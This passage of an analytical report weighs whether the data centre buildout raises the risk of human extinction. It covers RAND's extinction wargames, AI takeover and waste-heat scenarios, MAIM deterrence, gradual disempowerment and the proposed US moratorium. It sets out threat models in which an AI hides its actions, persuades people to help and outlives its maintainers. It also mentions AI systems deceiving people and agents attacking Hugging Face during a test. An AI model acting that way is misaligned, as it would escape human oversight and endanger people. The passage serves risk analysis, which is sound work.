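| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so humanity might recover even from the outcome in the last row. The survivors would also be the hardest people to kill, including those who live in remote places and those who isolated themselves when the danger became clear. Whatever killed everyone else would have failed to reach them, so an attacker would need another method.

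The RAND team examined three ways in which an AI might try to kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdict on each:

| Route | Main obstacle to extinction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People live in too many places | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Not clearly a likely extinction risk, but the team can't rule it out |
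| Geoengineering, here meaning deliberate heating of the planet | It would take large-scale industry that people might notice | A true extinction threat, but it is unclear what AI would contribute |

The finding on geoengineering is the most surprising, because ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction. Vermeer thinks people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team considers this a potential falsification of its hypothesis. But people could do it without AI, so it is evidence that extinction is physically possible and only weak evidence that AI makes it more likely.

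The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

According to Vermeer, an AI would fail unless it met all four requirements. Data centres mainly affect the last one, and their dependence on people weakens the simple argument that more chips mean more danger. Once enough people had died, according to the report, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. Building more data centres wouldn't solve this, because they would need power and repairs too. An AI could kill everyone and survive only if machines could already run the power stations and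 factories and do the repairs, or could take over this work very soon afterwards.

On RAND's analysis, even an AI that didn't care about its own survival would have to outlast the people who keep it running to kill everyone. It could start a disaster and then stop working, but killing the last isolated groups would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The RAND team didn't rule out extinction. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have seen systems deceive people. An AI could also combine methods, so that one reached the people another had missed. The team adds that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the original attack.

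### Whether extinction would have to be deliberate

The requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective conflicts with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people as a side effect of using the world's resources, while Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. He is probably right about an AI starting from today's position, when billions of people could notice a disaster and respond. His claim is less convincing for an AI that has already taken over, because nobody could then stop a harmful side effect, though the machines would still have to expand enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable.

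The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that conquerors rarely kill the whole population. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI might likewise need to kill relatively few people to gain control, and it could then cause extinction by any method and over any period it chose.

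This is a fair objection to the idea that an AI would have to kill everyone in a single attack. But the Dutch case is a poor guide to how many deaths would be required, because the country had already been fighting an invading army for several days. It also shows that a takeover need not cause extinction, since the great majority of the Dutch population survived the occupation. An AI in full control might be able to kill everyone, but whether it did would depend on its aims and whether it still needed people.

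Some commenters on the Observatory's reply thought it unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of killing everyone. One asked why the critics hadn't simply offered a counterexample. The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three RAND examined. That is true, so the study can't put an upper limit on the risk, but a method nobody can describe is hard to treat as evidence. RAND's own hypothesis has a similar weakness, since almost no scenario about future technology could be "conclusively" an extinction threat.

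In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human influence as separate outcomes, each of which needs its own evidence. In their chain of events, an initial failure affects the world and spreads, an attempt to stop it fails, and a global catastrophe follows from which humanity doesn't recover. They call for a separate argument for each link and don't estimate the probability of the whole chain.

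They agree with RAND that surviving populations make extinction much harder to explain than disaster, but they seem to disagree about intention. Their central thesis is that catastrophic risk from AI doesn't require hostility or any explicit intention to harm humanity, because badly chosen objectives, human misuse and careless organisations can all do great damage. But most of their examples, such as infrastructure failures or cyberattacks, lead at most to a collapse. They don't describe an accident that goes on to kill the last isolated communities, so their analysis doesn't refute Vermeer's claim that extinction would have to be deliberate.

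Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's ability to constrain them. The buildout could widen this gap if extra compute improved AI faster than it improved the safeguards. They acknowledge that nobody has a common scale for measuring capability and control, and that a wider gap doesn't prove that control has failed. The idea is a useful reminder to consider safeguards as well as chips, but it can't be used to calculate how many data centres are too many.

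Their notation does help to show what the gap between catastrophe and extinction means for the buildout. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids extinction, given that AI has caused a global catastrophe. Then

P(extinction through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Suppose, with invented figures, the buildout raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 12%. If Q, the chance that such a catastrophe leaves survivors, is 95%, the buildout adds 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percentage points, to the risk of extinction. If Q is 20%, because the catastrophe is a takeover by AI that can run without people, it adds 1.6 points. Most of the obstacles to extinction that RAND describes are reasons to think Q is high while AI depends on human workers, but they become much weaker once it doesn't.

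Vermeer goes further and rejects shutting AI development down as a precaution. He argues that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, and that they care about them a great deal. His study doesn't establish this, because the team deliberately avoided estimating how likely extinction is, and without some estimate nobody can say whether the benefits are worth the risk. His other proposals are more convincing, because fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics would all make extinction less likely, whether or not AI was the cause.

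### War over data centres

AI could also contribute to mass death without gaining power over anyone. A government that believes a rival state is about to build a superintelligence might fear that the rival will use it to dominate the world or will lose control of it. The government might then attack the rival's data centres, and if the rival retaliated, the fighting could escalate to nuclear war.

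*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each great power can sabotage the others' AI projects, none can expect a bid for domination to succeed, so none has much reason to try.

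A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing the data centres. Large data centres are hard to protect from any of these. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building them far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want states to say in advance what they would treat as a provocation, and to let rivals check that ordinary AI projects aren't secret attempts to build a superintelligence.

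*Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as a description of a situation that may soon exist, and denies that it calls for attacks. The analogy with nuclear weapons is imperfect, however. Nuclear deterrence mostly discourages states from using weapons they already have, and a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM would have to discourage states from finishing a piece of research. Progress towards superintelligence may be gradual and partly secret, so a government could misread an ordinary project and strike too early, or wait until it was too late. If a rival needed only a few more months, a government could be strongly tempted to attack first.

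*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to an AI race, and its reasoning is quite persuasive. Racing ahead gives rivals a reason to speed up, whereas mutual threats of sabotage slow everyone down. But the paper warns that deterrence could become dangerously unstable if better surveillance made covert sabotage impossible and better security defeated cyberattacks. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, and every attempt to stop a project would risk war.

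Better algorithms could also weaken deterrence. If AI can eventually advance quickly on a modest number of chips, destroying the largest sites won't stop a project for long, and an attacker would have to hit many more targets. MAIM works best if progress depends on huge data centres, which is also when building more of them would matter most to AI progress.

Governments have already attacked data centres. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and a coalition of the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. The strikes caused fires and cut the power. The United States and Israel had also attacked data centres in Tehran, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*. The Amazon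 sites were still offline six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (October 2026) describes further attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

These attacks support the claim that data centres are vulnerable and slow to repair. They are much weaker evidence that states would start a war out of fear of superintelligence. The Gulf war was already under way, and data centres are useful targets in any war because banks, businesses and governments depend on them. Experts cited by UNN also gave Amazon's $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government as a reason for the attacks. None of these strikes led to nuclear war, but an attack on a nuclear power's most valuable AI project, on its own territory, would be far more provocative.

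AI could make such a crisis harder to contain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated military systems may leave leaders less time to check what has happened, and that an error can look like a deliberate attack. Machines and people reacting to one another on incomplete information could then cause a war that no system had decided to start. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, researchers at RAND describe several ways AI could lead to a major war but don't expect one to happen.

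Even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Vermeer says that if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, they still couldn't reach everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland. Ash from the fires would fill the sky and cool the planet, but there would be less of it than after the impact that killed the dinosaurs. However, *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, says that human extinction in general may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out, and it counts nuclear weapons among the threats that people have created.

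A war over data centres would cause extinction only if several uncertain steps all happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one nuclear power attacks another's data centres, a 10% chance that the attack leads to full-scale nuclear war, and a 1% chance that the war kills everyone. The chance of nuclear war is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The figures are invented, but they show how someone could consider the risk of war over data centres terrible and still worry very little about extinction from it.

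More data centres wouldn't necessarily increase this risk. They could alarm a rival by bringing superintelligence closer, but the risk also depends on where and how states build them. If most of a country's AI chips are at a few remote sites, a rival could disable them with limited sabotage and few deaths. If the chips are in bunkers, or spread among hundreds of sites near cities, the rival would need a much larger attack, and the country attacked would find it much harder not to retaliate.

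## Heat, land and energy: could data centres crowd people out?

Most of the ways data centres could lead to extinction depend on the software they run. But data centres and their power plants also take up land, use energy and give off heat, which could in principle kill people directly. The simplest worry is that today's buildout harms the climate. A more extreme one is that AI systems in control of the world would keep building until nobody could live on Earth. Even if nobody seizes power, companies run by AI could outbid people for the land and energy people need to survive.

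### Today's electricity and emissions

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Their share is much higher in some places, such as the United States, where it is already over 7%, according to Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*.

Data centres account for a smaller share of carbon dioxide emissions than of electricity use, because cars, boilers and factories also burn fuel. If power stations produce about 40% of the carbon dioxide from energy, and the 1.5% of electricity that data centres use is as clean as average, data centres produce 0.4 × 1.5%, or about 0.6%, of the carbon dioxide from energy. This rough estimate leaves out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to nearly double by 2030, so their emissions could nearly double too unless the supply gets cleaner.

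That would make climate change slightly worse, which is a good reason to want cleaner power but a weak argument that data centres could cause extinction. Vermeer, who led RAND's study, doesn't expect ordinary climate change to wipe people out. Suppose he is too optimistic and climate change has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. If data centres caused 1% of the warming, and the risk rose in proportion, they would add one chance in 100,000. Both figures are invented, but the warming from data centres would have to be many times larger before it mattered much to human survival.

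### How much waste heat it would take

Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, even if the power station emits no carbon. Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* therefore describes waste heat as the next existential threat after carbon emissions. It reports that the researchers Balbi and Lingam suggest advanced civilisations might boil themselves to extinction, which could partly explain why nobody has found any.

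The heat from data centres is tiny at present. Spread over a year, 485 TWh is an average of about 55 gigawatts. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight, which is 2.2 million times as much. The planet keeps a steady temperature by radiating energy into space as fast as it absorbs it. If machines release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that heat away too. Since the radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature,

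warming in °C = 255 × ((1 + h)^(1/4) − 1)

where h is the waste heat as a fraction of the absorbed sunlight. The 255 is the temperature, in degrees above absolute zero, at which Earth radiates into space. The ground is about 33 °C warmer because of the greenhouse effect, which the formula holds constant. Today's data centres warm the planet by about 0.00003 °C in this way.

The table shows what would happen if data centres' energy use grew by 17% a year, which is close to its recent rate and means doubling every 4.4 years.

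| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Years at 17% growth | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 64 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | 18 | 78 | 6 °C |
| 100% | 21 | 93 | 48 °C |

Feedbacks would make the warming worse. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. With feedbacks, the 0.6 °C in the first row might be nearer 2 °C, and the planet in the last row would be far too hot for anyone to survive. But even the first row requires data centres to use about 60 times as much energy as humanity now uses in total.

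Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that if energy demand grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years. But they apply that growth rate to all human energy use, about 20 TW, when only data centres have been growing that fast. Starting from data centres' energy use alone would put the same limit about 106 years away. They also say that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which seems to be the figure for all data centres. They project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but the growth rates in their model put that nearer 2056.

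These corrections delay the result by decades but don't remove it, because with exponential growth the starting point matters much less than the growth rate. At 1% a year, Nachtrieb and Smith's limit is 1,000 years away. They mention several things that could slow growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of human-written text for training. They also suggest that companies will move data centres and solar panels into space, where the waste heat wouldn't warm Earth. One of them works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from such a move.

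### Where the energy would come from

Solar panels on the ground add little heat. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* explains that nearly all the sunlight captured on Earth ends up as heat anyway. A panel adds some heat if it is darker than the ground it covers, but much less than a nuclear reactor that supplies the same power.

A shortage of land would limit solar power instead. According to Do the Math, a blog hosted by the University of California, San Diego, panels covering all the world's land could generate about 7,000 TW. If their energy use grew by 17% a year, data centres would need that much in 75 years. Panels would then cover every field and forest, so people would starve for lack of farmland long before waste heat killed them.

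Fossil fuels and uranium wouldn't last long enough to heat the planet as much as the Sun does. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium contain about 644,000 exajoules, enough to produce heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight for about 17 years. The carbon dioxide would do far more damage than the heat. Machines would need nuclear fusion or power beamed down from space to match all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, to supply that much heat for about four million years, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant.

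### Why overheating presupposes a takeover

Waste heat threatens extinction mainly if AI systems have already taken control. People who were still in charge would have decades to notice the heat and stop building, since electricity would become expensive and the warming would be easy to measure. People have been slow to deal with climate change despite similar warnings, so they might let the heat cause a lot of damage. They would be much less likely to let it kill everyone, because the harm would grow as construction continued and they could stop at any point.

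Yudkowsky and Soares assume a takeover by a superintelligence. According to Mindplex's critical review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, they stress that the superintelligence's industry could make Earth uninhabitable through waste heat or by-products alone. RAND's point about isolated survivors would not hold in that case, because heat on this scale would reach people on remote islands and at the poles, and those in bunkers would eventually run out of food.

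Machines in control might also expand faster than 17% a year. If their industry doubled every year, the 21 doublings in the table would take 21 years. But an AI would have some reason to slow down or move its computers into space, because computers get harder to cool as the planet heats up.

Moving data centres into space might not save us. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay, suggests that an AI might burn Earth's living things as fuel, or enclose the Sun in solar collectors and leave Earth to freeze. The essay estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. Even if that is right, the AI could burn it only once, for ten days' worth of sunlight. Enclosing the Sun is a more serious threat because it would kill everyone even if the AI had no interest in Earth's resources.

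Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI harvesting the Sun's energy could let sunlight reach Earth and lose almost none of it. An AI that cared about people even slightly would probably do so. One that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even that little energy, unless people had something to offer in return. The outcome depends much more on the AI's aims than on how much energy it could gain.

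The heat also depends very little on how many data centres people build now. If the world had half as many when machines took over, their industry would need one more doubling to produce the same heat, which would take 4.4 years at 17% growth a year, or one year if the industry doubled annually. Building more now could still make a takeover more likely, but the heat adds almost nothing to the case against building data centres.

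### How people could lose out without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product. Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers.

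If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people stay fairly rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities. Businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains that provide food, because serving AI systems is more profitable.

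The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, explains that comparative advantage can keep people employed however good AI becomes, but only while something limits the supply of AI without also limiting the supply of people. Suppose an hour of computing could produce either $500 of drug research or $20 of bookkeeping. As long as chips are scarce, their owner will use them for the research and pay a person to do the bookkeeping, even if the AI is better at both. But if owners can always turn more energy into more computing, they will eventually have enough for the bookkeeping too, and they will be competing for the energy that people need.

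A person could then have a job and still be unable to live on it. Suppose someone earns $60 a day and spends $15 on the energy for their food, heating and transport. If AI companies drive the price of energy up fivefold, the same energy costs $75. Noah Smith compares this to what happened to horses, which people stopped keeping once motor vehicles made better use of the land and labour. He also mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions, and that growing cash crops is thought to have made worse.

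Horses are a poor comparison because they couldn't own property, vote or rebel. The famine is more worrying because it suggests that markets can take resources from poor people even when the result is mass death. But India was then under British rule, so its people had little say over the government that might have protected them, and the great majority still survived.

Data centres are still far too small to cause shortages of this kind worldwide. Their 55 gigawatts are about 0.3% of the energy humanity uses. On Do the Math's assumptions, solar panels could generate that much on about 1,100 square kilometres, roughly the area of Hong Kong, though real solar farms need several times more land because of the gaps between panels. If their energy use grew 17% a year, data centres would take about 38 years to use as much as humanity uses today. They can raise local prices much sooner, and many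 people already oppose them because of household electricity bills and worries about water.

### Law, ownership and voters

People also own most of the things that AI companies would have to buy. A farmer who sells land to a data centre at a high price gets richer, and shareholders profit as the companies grow. The people in danger are those who live on their wages and own little, which includes much of the world's population. Noah Smith suggests that governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds, or reserve some land and energy for human use. He also thinks that limiting the physical resources devoted to AI would be good in the long run, but he opposes banning data centres now because it would damage the American economy.

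Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last. If people live on payments from the state, the state has power over them but no longer needs their taxes. They compare this to governments funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. AI could also replace police and soldiers, who might otherwise refuse orders, and help a government stop protests before they grow. Companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Countries that held back on AI might fall behind their rivals.

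This explains well how rights could weaken, but it doesn't show that they would fail everywhere. Oil-rich governments often give their citizens little say, yet many support them generously. Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the opposition it would provoke. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious conflict, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies.

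Jedlička overstates this a little, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protests and regulation and explain why both might fail. But he is right that people who see their living standards falling would probably fight back, and they would have the most power early on, while the economy still needed them. Current opposition to data centres shows that people can organise against AI long before it threatens their survival. Even so, Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before it arrives.

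### From poverty to extinction

Even if these protections failed, most people could become poor or powerless without humanity dying out. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that if competition with AI left people with extremely low wellbeing, this should count as an existential threat alongside extinction. That is a reasonable view about what matters, but it broadens the definition of an existential threat and is not evidence that everyone would die.

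Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up until a shock causes collapse, has the same limitation. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fake. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. Vredenburgh compares this sort of risk to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually reduce their reserves and seem sound until a shock makes many of them fail. Accumulating harms might likewise go unnoticed until it is too late, but economies recover from financial crises, and even a permanent collapse could leave millions of people alive.

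*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a flowchart to show how lost jobs could leave people unable to afford "basic survival needs". The flowchart is based on a scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it clarifies the steps but isn't evidence that they are likely. Kulveit and colleagues go further and say disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because it would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources to flourish. But people need far less to survive than to flourish, and a small community with farmland could live without taking part in the AI economy.

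To cause extinction, the competition would have to take that farmland too, along with the property of the rich people who own the AI companies. Owners wouldn't knowingly let their own companies starve them, so they would have to lose control of those companies, and governments would have to stop enforcing their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possible because some AI systems might effectively own themselves. By then AI would hold power that people couldn't take back, so the gradual route is also a takeover, even if no system planned it. People would still die only if the systems in control left them too little to live on.

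The number of data centres matters more on this route than it does for waste heat. If computing stays scarce, comparative advantage protects people's wages, so a limit on total computing power or its energy use would address the problem directly, while a rule that considered each site separately might not. Vredenburgh points out that a single decision to develop or deploy AI can add very little risk even when the decisions together add a great deal. A planning authority that looked only at the risk from each site could therefore approve every application. Governments have time to set an overall limit, because at 17% annual growth data centres wouldn't reach 5% of humanity's present energy use until about 2043.

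## The proposed US moratorium on new data centres

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, proposed a law to halt data centre construction across the United States until Congress has passed broad legislation on AI. If building data centres makes extinction more likely, such a law should reduce the risk. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez mention extinction, but most of their demands concern jobs, electricity bills and the environment.

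### What the bill would ban

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site, whatever its size, that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill doesn't define "at scale", so regulators and courts would have to decide how small a site could be and still count. The bill also covers any site above 20 MW that either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, enough for about 20 AI chips, or cools its hardware with liquid. Amazon's site at New Carlisle is about 50 times the 20 MW threshold, so the ban would apply to sites much smaller than the giant campuses where companies train leading models.

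The bill would stop work on half-finished sites as well as new ones. Existing data centres could keep running, but their owners couldn't upgrade them. The bill doesn't define an upgrade. If putting new chips in an old building counts as one, computing capacity in the United States would barely grow. If it doesn't, companies could keep replacing old chips with faster ones.

The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that meet all of these conditions:

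- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and don't threaten people's wellbeing, their rights or "the future of humanity".
- Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public gets a share of AI companies' wealth.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and nearby communities can reject them.
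- One of the laws expressly ends the moratorium.

Congress would find it very hard to meet all these conditions, since nobody knows how to prevent all job losses from AI. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium, so it might last from a few months to many years.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws yet, so the ban would at first apply to almost every country, including American allies. It would make it harder for companies to build data centres abroad instead. How much harder is unclear, because Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and the effect would depend on how far the US government could control sales of chips that never enter the United States.

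### The sponsors' reasons

According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the export ban would stop a race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or "to build an AI that destroys the planet". In the bill, Sanders cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe us out at 10 to 20%. But Hinton's warning is one of ten in a list, and six of the others are about AI or robots replacing workers. A second list contains calls for regulation or a pause, mostly on safety grounds.

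Two of the people on the second list, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. The bill would impose the moratorium whether or not other countries slowed down, and would use the export ban to put pressure on them.

Only the first condition for lifting the moratorium directly relates to extinction, and it covers the release of products, not their training. This is a serious gap because an AI system can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and in *AI 2027* the dangerous system does most of its damage before the public can use it. A company could meet every condition in the bill and still train a superintelligence for its own use. Unlike the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares drafted, the bill doesn't limit how much compute anyone may use for training once the moratorium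 ends.

### State pauses and the midterm elections

The bill initially seemed unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

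Several states acted sooner. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), but New York became the first state to put one into force, in July. New York's order pauses state environmental permits for sites of at least 50 MW for up to a year (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*). New York has hardly any data centres (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026), so the immediate effect is small.

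Texas matters far more. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until the state completed an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026) reports that the pause covers sites of 75 MW or more and that Abbott also halted environmental permits in September. By Lacalle's figures, this put almost 20% of planned US data centre capacity at risk of delay.

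In the November midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Two weeks later, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). It is less clear what will happen in Texas, where Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the election for governor. Lacalle says she promised a formal moratorium, but The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* counts her among the winners who want to make data centres benefit their communities, not stop them entirely.

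Sanders made extinction much more central to his case in a Senate speech in December. He called AI a national emergency and warned that it "could escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity". He admitted that he isn't an expert and that the fears might be misplaced, but said he would rather be safe than sorry.

Most people who oppose data centres do so for reasons other than the risk of human extinction. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but disputes many claims about its environmental harm, discusses a Heatmap poll in which opponents gave their reasons in their own words, and very few mentioned anything like an AI takeover. Sanders similarly said on The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* that people ask whether their children will have jobs, whether they will have any privacy, and why they should help big companies.

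Even so, in a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Many of them apparently don't connect that danger to a building site near their home. But in May, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, according to Gallup figures in Platformer, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

### How long a ban would delay AI

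Masley reports that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centres were built elsewhere. Masley doesn't explain how Narayanan reached this figure, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer for a state with very few data centres.

The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Suppose it would triple again during the year of the ban, from 1 unit to 3, and the ban blocks a share s of the 2 new units. The stock then ends the year at 3 − 2s, and the delay is the time it needs to grow from there to 3:

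delay in years = ln(3 ÷ (3 − 2s)) ÷ ln 3

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses Lacalle's figure that 78% of the world's new AI compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026. It also assumes that Texas would have received 20% of the American share.

| Where construction stops for a year | Share of the world's new compute | Delay to the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| A state with hardly any data centres | 0.1% | 5 hours |
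| An average US state | 1.6% | 3.5 days |
| Texas | 16% | 5 weeks |
| The whole United States | 78% | 8 months |
| The whole world | 100% | 12 months |

On these assumptions, Narayanan's estimate is about right for New York but much too low for Texas. The Texas figure is rough because a share of planned sites isn't the same as a share of one year's chips. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 100 for the delay to be only hours.

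State bans on new data centres affect where companies build much more than how much they build. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* calls state control over data centres largely an illusion, because if one state doesn't build them, another will. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* agrees that developers move to places with weaker rules, and gives the example of a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. But it takes this as a reason for a national ban.

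This also makes it hard to interpret counts of projects that local opposition has stopped. Platformer cites Data Center Watch's count of at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The count includes projects that were only delayed, and it doesn't show how many companies found another site.

The effect of a ban also depends on which data centres it stops. Masley says companies train leading models at perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from angry neighbours, and he knows of no local ban that has stopped work at one of them. He thinks most restrictions make AI slower and more expensive for the public without affecting the dangerous training runs. This gives good reason to expect little delay from local bans, but less reason to think they have no effect on risk, because customers' payments help fund training and Karnofsky's argument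 about takeover depends on how many copies of a system can run at once.

A national ban would be harder to avoid. Some people who fear extinction but oppose the bill guess that even a year-long freeze would delay the best AI by only months. Existing data centres would keep running, and companies could spend their construction money on better research or on power supplies to use once the ban ended.

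They could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025. If it raised that share to three-quarters, its research compute would grow by 50% without any new chips. At the rate the world's stock has been growing, this would make up for more than four months of the freeze. But OpenAI would lose revenue, and it could make this shift only once.

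AI methods would keep improving during a freeze, but probably more slowly. Suppose half of AI progress comes directly from extra compute and the other half from better methods, and half of the improvement in methods also depends on extra compute. If compute stopped growing, AI would advance at a quarter of its usual speed, and a year's freeze would delay it by nine months. Nine months is probably a little too high for a short freeze, because researchers would still have ideas from earlier experiments to develop.

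A longer halt could have a much larger effect if it started early. One forecaster used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of permanently stopping the growth of research compute. A stop in 2027 delayed the first AI able to take over coding from 2030 to 2039, but a stop in 2029 delayed it by only about a year, because companies would already have most of the chips they needed. These results depend on one model and assume that compute stops growing everywhere, which an American law might not achieve. But they suggest that a ban would lose most of its effect if it took years to pass.

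### Whether China would gain

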